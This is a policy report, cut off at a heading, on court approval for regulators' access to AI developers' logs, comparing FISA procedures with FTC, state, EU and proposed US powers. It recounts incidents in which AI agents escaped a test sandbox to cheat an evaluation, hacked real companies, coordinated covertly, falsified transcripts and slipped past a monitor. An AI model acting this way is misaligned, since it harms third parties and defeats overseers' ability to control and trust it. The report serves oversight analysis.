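# Court approval for government access to AI developers' internal logs, and how far the FISA warrant model applies

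## What developers' logs contain and how the FISA court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Under it, a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court or FISA Court, approves wiretaps and searches in secret, nearly always after hearing only the government. The developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models keep internal logs, which are their own records of what their models and staff did, including model transcripts and staff messages. A regulator that wanted those logs without the developer's consent would need legal authority to get them. One option is an order from a judge who, like a FISA judge, considers the request in private. Congress wrote FISA for spying cases, not company regulation, so it serves here only as an analogy. Each safeguard has to be compared separately,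 because some parts of the procedure may suit a developer's records much better than others.

### What the logs showed in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the intrusion, but the company could not tell which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, had got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat on a test of hacking skill.

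The two companies made the match by comparing records. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys on 20 July among files that its AI agents (models set to work on their own) had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and an OpenAI hostname. Although Hugging Face had these clues, most of what is now known about the cause comes from OpenAI.

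The technical report also lists several missed chances. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared software server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July led to the discovery that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. The evidence that OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warnings is in alert histories and staff messages. Investigators could not have found it from the damage at Hugging Face or from a full set of model transcripts.

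Anthropic's case is a clearer example, because the logs were the only evidence anyone had. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two organisations the company managed to reach had noticed nothing. An inquiry would therefore not have started with a victim's complaint.

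The July count of 141,006 was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search, which it had delegated to AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. A regulator who had accepted the July count would have relied on an incomplete search as well as on the records themselves.

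Even complete logs do not prove why a model acted as it did. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and these reasoning traces are the closest thing to a statement of motive. In July Anthropic relied on them to say that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the internet was a simulation. It later concluded, mostly because of experiments, that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Researchers restarted the model Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator would need access to the model to run such experiments, so an order that produced only documents would not let it test the model's stated reasons.

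Developers' logs can also be falsified or incomplete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, often because the system had reset, and none recorded times for individual actions. The investigators still reconstructed a detailed account from the transcripts, but whoever receives such logs will have to ask how the developer made and kept them.

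### Who holds the logs, and what Congress got

The developer holds the logs, and so far outsiders have seen only what it agreed to show. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flagged in the text. They describe the staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. Anthropic later gave METR broader terms: eight weeks with an option to extend, transcripts from outside the period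 of the incidents, and interviews with employees who were free to share confidential information. Both arrangements depend on the developer's consent, and a developer with something to hide would presumably offer less.

On 10 August, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led letters from members of Congress to Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatories, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In the letter to Anthropic, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published, the members asked for public release of the logs. They also asked for the models' reasoning traces or, failing that, a detailed description of what the traces showed about how each model came to choose hacking and whether it had reasoned about concealment. Both companies replied by the end of August, but neither released the logs.

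Casar (2026) told Anthropic that it had not fully answered his questions, including those about the task prompts and reasoning traces. He added that nobody outside the company could check its assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. In his letter to OpenAI, he criticized the outside review more sharply, writing that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release.

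A letter from individual members does not oblige anyone to hand over anything, so the outcome is not surprising. The members had asked for publication. Anthropic had said in July that it was holding back most transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, though it eventually published the Mythos 5 transcript. Protecting those organisations is a fair reason not to publish transcripts, but a much weaker reason not to show them to a government investigator bound to confidentiality. A court-supervised procedure would deal with this kind of confidential access.

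### Four kinds of log

"Logs" is a loose word for records that differ a good deal in what they reveal and about whom.

| Kind of log | What it can show | Whose interests it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Model transcripts and reasoning traces | What a model did, step by step, and the reasons it gave | The company; anyone whose data the model took; users, if the transcript comes from a product |
| Training and evaluation records | The tasks, data, prompts and scoring that shaped or tested a model | Mainly the company, since these are its most valuable trade secrets |
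| Access records | Which person or program entered which system, when, and what alarms followed | Staff, whose working days they trace; the company's security |
| Staff messages | Who knew of a problem, when, and what they decided | Staff; the company, including its dealings with its lawyers |

The transcripts in the first row need the most care. Test transcripts involve few if any users, and Anthropic says its hacking tests ran on equipment with no access to customer data. Test transcripts can still contain other people's secrets. In the worst of Anthropic's July incidents, the model extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Product transcripts, by contrast, are users' private conversations. A developer can choose to give up its own secrecy, but it is much less clear whether it can give up its users', and the users would not be present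 at a hearing between a regulator and the developer.

Training records raise the more ordinary problem of commercial secrecy. One of the redactions that Wijk and colleagues flagged was made on intellectual property grounds and covered how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. Staff messages raise the issue of legal privilege. OpenAI's outside lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike to help with the response, so OpenAI may be able to argue that part of the incident record is confidential legal work.

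The volume of the logs also makes them hard to review. The three outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents read the transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of which the investigators had to take on trust. They found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated, so it raised no alarm. A regulator with an order for "the logs" would probably copy them in bulk and search them by machine, with the same risk of error. Intelligence agencies have long had to handle bulk records of this kind, which is one reason to look at the law that governs them.

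### FISA in outline

A warrant is a judge's advance permission for officials to search a place or seize something. A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony, which the recipient can usually contest in court before complying. *In camera* review is a judge's private examination of material. In an *ex parte* proceeding, only one side takes part. Judges approve ordinary search warrants ex parte, without hearing from the suspect, so one-sided approval is not unique to FISA.

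Congress passed FISA after revelations in the 1970s that federal agencies had spied widely on Americans. Ballotpedia's *United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* traces both the act and the court to the findings of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry that set out how the executive branch had abused its electronic surveillance powers. Before 1978 the executive had largely authorised its own intelligence wiretaps, and the act required it to get a judge's approval. FISA therefore limited a power that the government was already using, whereas a FISA-style court for developers' logs might be created along with a new power.

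Eleven federal district judges sit on the FISA Court. The Chief Justice picks them without a Senate vote on the appointment. The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* requires that they come from at least seven of the regional judicial circuits and that at least three live within 20 miles of Washington. They serve a single seven-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. The work is part-time. Judges generally preside for a week at a time in rotation and otherwise hear their usual cases at home, according to *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, the intelligence agencies' public explainer. They are therefore generalists, with no standing technical expertise in surveillance or AI.

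If the court denies an application, the government can appeal to the three-judge FISA Court of Review. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, notes that the Court of Review had no occasion to meet until 2002, so the government went 24 years without appealing a denial.

An individual order, which covers a single target, usually starts with FBI agents who want to watch someone. Justice Department lawyers review the request and draft the application, and a federal officer swears to the facts. The Attorney General, or one of a few senior officials who can act in that role, must approve the application before it goes to the court. The application names or describes the target and explains why the government believes the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) explains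 that the application must also describe the information sought, disclose earlier applications and propose minimisation procedures, which are rules on what the government may keep, use and share. A senior official certifies that obtaining foreign intelligence is a "significant purpose" of the surveillance.

One judge then reads the application ex parte, meaning without hearing from the target. To sign the order, the judge must find probable cause (roughly, a reasonable basis in fact) to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using or about to use the phone line, account or premises in question.

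The statutory text published by GovInfo, the government's official repository, allows surveillance under an order for as long as its purpose requires, up to 90 days, or up to a year when the target is a foreign power. In 2024 Congress raised the limit from 120 days to a year for foreign agents who are not "US persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents), according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code, so older copies of the law are out of date on this point. To continue surveillance past an order's limit, the government has to apply again. The same amendment removed a paragraph that required a judge extending an order to make new findings, just as for a first order. Presumably the ordinary requirements for any application now cover those findings, and the current text still provides for the same judge to hear extension applications.

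In an emergency, the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General start surveillance without an order after reasonably determining that there is no time to get one and that the facts would support one. The government must notify a FISA judge when the Attorney General makes this decision and submit a full application within seven days. A narrow class of surveillance needs no court order for up to a year. In these cases, the government must listen only to channels that foreign powers alone use and be unlikely to pick up any American's communications.

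Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court approved the government's procedures rather than each target. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification with their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collected. After the court had reviewed the procedures, officials picked the targets themselves. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, all of them foreigners believed to be abroad, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The nearest equivalent for AI would be a court that approved a regulator's inspection programme each year without reviewing individual demands for logs. A sunset clause repealed the section on 12 June 2026, days after renewal talks collapsed over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting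 intelligence director, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027 because the court approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets existing certifications run to their end. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the same date. Communications companies must still comply until then. In early December it remained unsettled whether Congress would revive the section through the annual defence bill.

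The rest of FISA is mostly intact. The sunset removed all of Title VII, which contained Section 702 and some neighbouring provisions on Americans abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court still exists and can still issue individual orders for electronic surveillance (Title I), physical searches (Title III), and devices that record whom a person contacts but not what they say (Title IV).

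Title V, on business records, also survives, but it covers only four kinds of business: common carriers such as airlines and bus lines, hotels and other public accommodation, storage facilities, and vehicle rental firms. An AI developer is not obviously any of these. The records must also pertain to an agent of a foreign power, so even if a developer did fall within the list, Title V would not cover its logs in a case like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, where no foreign power was involved.

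### Four test situations

How well a FISA-type procedure fits a developer depends heavily on the facts, so this report applies the safeguards to four hypothetical cases. The first is close to what happened in the summer of 2026.

- **Situation A, the cooperative developer.** A developer discovers that one of its models broke into another company during a test, reports the incident and offers to help. The regulator wants complete transcripts and the record of who knew what, and has no reason to think that the developer will destroy or hide them.
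- **Situation B, the deleted logs.** After a similar incident a former employee tells the regulator that engineers are erasing transcripts and access records. Advance notice of a demand would give them time to finish.
- **Situation C, the foreign agent.** An engineer appears to be copying a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, for a foreign intelligence service, and the employer suspects nothing. Investigators want the engineer's access records and messages without alerting the engineer.
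- **Situation D, the hidden loyalty.** The leaders of a developer appear to have trained a model to favour them secretly, even when it works for customers or for the government. The people who would receive a demand for the training records are the ones under suspicion.

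## Who can demand a developer's records now, and under the pending bills

No federal law written for AI gives a US regulator the right to read a developer's internal logs. Officials who want them have to use general investigative powers, wait for the developer's own reports, or rely on its voluntary cooperation. Two 2026 proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to congressional offices, would add to those options. The European Union already has its own powers. Most of these schemes involve judges, but usually only after a developer has refused a demand or an official has decided to stop a model.

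### Subpoenas from Congress and the FTC

The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI in August had no power to demand records. A committee subpoena requires the chair or a majority of the committee, and the signatories belonged to the minority party in the House. Anyone who defies a committee subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat depends partly on whether the administration wants the records disclosed.

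CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

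In consumer protection cases the FTC normally uses a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and which the press tends to call one. The FTC can use it to require documents, written answers and testimony. No judge sees it beforehand. The commissioners vote to authorise the investigation, and one of them signs the demand. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, generally within 20 days. If the FTC declines, the company can still refuse to comply, and the agency then has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. Refusing costs the company little more than legal fees until the court orders it to comply. If it still refuses, it risks being held in contempt. Courts generally enforce demands that fall within an agency's authority and cover relevant material, so refusing mostly just delays compliance.

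The restriction on what the FTC can investigate limits the agency more than the procedure does. It can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, including whether a developer's public statements about safety matched what its staff knew, and staff messages would be good evidence of that. A model breaking into another company during a test fits that authority less well, because the FTC would have to argue that the developer's carelessness did substantial harm to consumers.

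This procedure is workable in Situation A, where the developer is already cooperating. It is a poor fit for Situation B, because the people erasing logs would learn from the demand which logs matter, possibly weeks before they have to produce any. A demand does increase their legal risk, since destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but prosecutors would still have to discover the deletion and prove intent. In Situation C, investigators could bypass the FTC and seek a criminal search warrant or, since the engineer may be working for a foreign power, an individual FISA order.

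### Reports that the developer writes

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill before it became law, wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed.

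The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face unless its agents' conduct fell into the deception category. The 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, so it would not have begun for Anthropic's incidents until the company searched its own logs.

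New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely but gives developers 72 hours to file reports. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will receive them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These reports give both states only the developer's account of its logs. An official who doubted that account would have to open an investigation and use ordinary subpoenas, which would give the developer the same notice as an FTC demand. Because Anthropic's July count was incomplete, an official might want to check even an honest report.

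### Voluntary access before release

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is close to licensing in practice.

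Access to a model is useful for experiments like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, but it does not reveal who ignored an alarm or whether somebody deleted a transcript. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the framework also covers test records or incident logs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration has refused to release information about it.

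The framework is officially voluntary, with no published terms and no stated penalty for declining a request. But any developer considering declining will know that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. A developer that agrees to a request is treated as having volunteered, so it has no formal way to contest the request.

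### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much more definite authority, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who resist. Under Article 91, it can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documentation the act obliges them to keep, along with any additional information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information and set a deadline. The additional information could well include incident logs, particularly because the act separately requires providers of the riskiest models to track, document and report serious incidents.

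Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate the model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough, or when it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements to separate implementing rules. Those details matter because access to a model is different from access to records of what it has done inside the company.

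No court approves either request in advance, though the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending one. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before imposing the fine, but the deadline for handing over the records may come first. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article provides for surprise searches like those EU competition officials can make, so in Situation B the European request has the same weakness as the American subpoena.

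### The House bill and its auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act to replace the states' rules with one federal scheme. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, with Energy and Commerce in the lead (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

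The duties grow with the size of the company. A "frontier developer" has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" one has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" one, those thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a statement, Rep. Obernolte's office defended this approach as a way to spare smaller companies unnecessary federal red tape.

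Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor would get access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer could require the auditor to work on site and forbid copying documents or taking notes. The government would get a redacted report from this audit rather than the underlying records, though a separate clause on redactions appears to entitle the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, to the full report.

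The stronger access provisions apply only to very large developers, which would have to retain an "independent verification organisation" (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. Under section 5(e), the developer must give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer can impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. Unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, an IVO could insist on the records from May as reasonably necessary and, if the developer still refused, report the refusal to the government.

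The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot edit the findings before Commerce sees them. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk, "including after a critical safety incident". Section 5(n), probably the bill's most important provision on this subject, requires both the developer and the IVO to give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the unredacted report "and supporting materials upon request".

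No judge approves any of this. The officials do not have to suspect a violation or explain why they want the material, whereas European officials must at least state the purpose of a request. The IVO's own request must be reasonably necessary, but the bill names nobody to check that in advance. The decision to look inside the company, which a judge makes under FISA, falls to a private professional whom the company hired.

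It is less clear how much material section 5(n) would cover, because the bill does not define "supporting materials". The term could include every transcript that the IVO examined, or only the items that the report relies on. Under the narrower reading, if the IVO read the transcripts on the developer's premises and took nothing away, the developer would decide what to produce. Neither reading covers logs that the IVO never asked to see, and since a single company can have hundreds of millions of transcripts, those will be nearly all of them.

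A developer that obstructs its IVO faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The list of provisions that carry this penalty omits section 5(n). If a developer gives its IVO access but refuses to give the Attorney General the supporting materials, the only remedy in the section is a lawsuit for an injunction. The omission may be a drafting error, but as written, a contested government demand would go before a federal judge with the developer present, much like a contested subpoena.

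A penalty of a million dollars a day is also a much lighter burden for a larger company. The smallest company in the top tier has a turnover of about $1.7 billion a year, so the European maximum of 3% would be about $50 million, the same as 50 days of the American penalty. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, and the American penalty would take more than four years to reach that amount at one violation a day. A very rich developer with something serious to hide might prefer paying the American penalty to complying.

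The access provisions barely mention users. A developer may impose security rules on an IVO to protect trade secrets and business information, but the text does not mention customers' conversations. It mentions personal information only as something a company may remove from the public version of a report. If an IVO examined product transcripts, they could reach the Attorney General, who runs federal criminal prosecutions, under section 5(n). The bill has no rule on what the Justice Department may then use them for, though it does exempt the material from public records requests.

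### Incident reports under the House bill

The FRONTIER Act would also require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Its definition of an incident resembles California's but doesn't require that anyone die or be injured. "Loss of control of such model" is enough, so OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The report need contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but the Under Secretary can add to the list by regulation. A future Under Secretary could use that power to require the relevant logs along with the report. Large developers would also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months.

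Members of the public could report incidents confidentially through the same channel, so the former employee in Situation B could use it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the scheme itself. The criticism is fair, because an employee could use the channel to report that a model had escaped but not that the company was misleading its auditor, and nothing in the bill protects the employee from dismissal.

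The bill also does not let anyone issue a preservation order. Developers must keep audit and assessment reports, the materials supporting an assessment, and whatever they redact from their publications. The bill imposes no general duty to keep transcripts or access records, so engineers could delete most logs without breaching it, as long as no report depended on them. The Under Secretary's best response to the tip in Situation B would be an extra assessment, which begins with a request to the developer.

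The scheme mostly does not cover Situation C. Theft of model weights is a reportable incident, but an employer that does not suspect a theft will not report one, and the IVO works through the employer. It is less clear whether the scheme covers the hidden loyalty in Situation D. A model that secretly favours the company's leaders is not evading the developer's control, since the leaders control it. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes evading the control of "a user of such model", which might cover customers whose interests the model works against. Even then, the definition would require a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an IVO did investigate, it would be requesting the training records from the leaders under suspicion.

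### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power does not extend to collecting records, but Section 8 contains most of the Act's procedure, which offers a useful contrast with FISA.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order. The developer must get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger is too imminent to allow this. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April, so the Secretary may have only five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it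 on new findings.

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" and bears the burden of showing that the evidence is adequate. The bill makes no exception for confidential sources. If the Secretary relied on a tip from the former employee in Situation B, the developer would see the tip. The developer would get more information than a FISA target normally gets, but an informant might reasonably decide not to come forward. The department that issued the order also holds the hearing, and the Secretary can choose a hearing officer to conduct it.

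Courts can review an order only once it is final, except for constitutional challenges. The federal district court in Washington then has exclusive jurisdiction and applies a deferential standard, setting the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer may lose the use of its model for 45 days without any judge considering whether the facts justified it. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

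These orders could give officials an indirect way to obtain the logs. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary could probably require proof from the developer's records as one of those conditions. Few companies would argue for long about the scope of the request while a valuable product was switched off.

Section 8 would also become the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not repeat its June use of export controls for the same kind of reason, but the FTC could still demand documents. States could no longer impose their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, although their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

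### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October, and a company spokesperson confirmed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, read the 37-page text and found it unfinished. The findings section was empty, and several penalties and time limits were bracketed or blank. The draft would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill.

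Here too, the evaluators would be private. They would assess the most powerful models every 180 days and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator trying to be easy to work with will not ask for internal logs such as the May records.

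The draft's main safeguard for developers is court approval. The House bill would let Commerce block a model by its own order, but under the draft it would have to petition a federal court in Washington, and the first suspension would last 45 days. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. As Hashim describes it, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.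 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

A high standard of proof makes access to records more important, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If he is right, Commerce would have to build an independent case without being able to collect the evidence independently. This seems a more serious flaw than the involvement of a judge, which is a reasonable check on a power that could cost a company billions.

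Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that the company wants Commerce to be able to go to court backed by an evaluator's assessment. He wrote that the standard should guard against abuse without being so high that nobody ever uses the power, and compared the arrangement to the way courts handle urgent workplace safety and chemical risks. He also said that the text was never a full list of what Anthropic wants. The company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, as Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino indicated that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He welcomed further discussion of the blocking standard but did not commit to new wording, and his four points did not include the government's own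 access to records.

Mowshowitz's comparison with workplace safety may help the critics more than it helps Anthropic. He observes that under the federal workplace safety law, the government can ask a district court to stop an imminent danger and can get a temporary order without notice to the company. This is a closer precedent for Situation B than anything in FISA, because the regulator applies urgently to an ordinary federal judge, without the other side present, against a business that nobody accuses of spying. However, the order stops a dangerous activity and does not require the company to hand over records.

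### The powers compared

The table covers the powers already in force and those in the two proposals.

| Power | What officials can get | Who authorises it | Whether the developer is heard first | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | A committee chair or majority | It can object to the committee | Possible prosecution for contempt of Congress |
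| FTC demand | Documents, written answers and testimony about unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC | Yes, if it objects; the FTC must then go to court | None until a court orders compliance, then contempt |
| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | Incident reports and risk summaries that the developer writes | The statutes themselves | No individual demand to contest | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
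| Executive Order 14409 | Models before release; other terms unpublished | The developer, by agreeing | It can decline | No stated penalty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documentation, further information, access to the model and source code | The European Commission | Before a fine, but not always before the deadline | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(e) | Unredacted records, systems and staff, for the auditor | The auditor, by request | No hearing | Up to $1 million a day |
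| FRONTIER Act, section 5(n) | The auditor's unredacted report and supporting materials | The Under Secretary or the Attorney General, by request | Only if it refuses and the government sues | An injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Suspension or restriction of a model | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators' warnings and the developer's incident reports; suspension of a model | A federal court, for a suspension | The court must weigh the harm to the developer | Several amounts still blank |

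## What a judge would have to find before ordering access

Under most current powers, officials can demand a developer's records before a judge considers whether they have good reason. A FISA-type procedure would require a judge's approval first, so its protection would depend mostly on what the judge had to find. The main finding in an individual FISA order is that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That finding would not suit a domestic AI company, but the Constitution leaves Congress considerable room to require a different one.

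### The findings in an individual FISA order

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 1804* requires the senior official who certifies an application to state that the information sought is foreign intelligence (broadly, information about foreign threats, national defence or foreign affairs) and that it "cannot reasonably be obtained by normal investigative techniques". The official must also give the basis for both statements.

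The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* then requires the judge to find that:

- a federal officer made the application and the Attorney General approved it;
- the sworn facts establish probable cause that the target is either a foreign power or its agent;
- there is probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each place or facility under surveillance, such as a phone line or an account;
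- the proposed minimisation procedures meet the statutory definition; and
- the application is complete and, if the target is a US person, the official's certifications are not "clearly erroneous".

The judge checks some of these points much more closely than others. The judge reads the sworn facts and decides independently whether there is probable cause, but mostly relies on the official's certification that normal techniques would fail. The judge can reject that certification only if the target is a US person and the official is clearly wrong. Once the judge has made all the findings, the judge "shall" issue the order, either as requested or with changes. The test does not include weighing the value of the surveillance against the harm to the target.

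A judge also may not treat a US person as a foreign agent "solely upon the basis of activities protected by the first amendment". The word "solely" makes this a fairly weak protection for speech, since the government can still cite a target's speech alongside other evidence.

### Why the foreign-power finding does not fit

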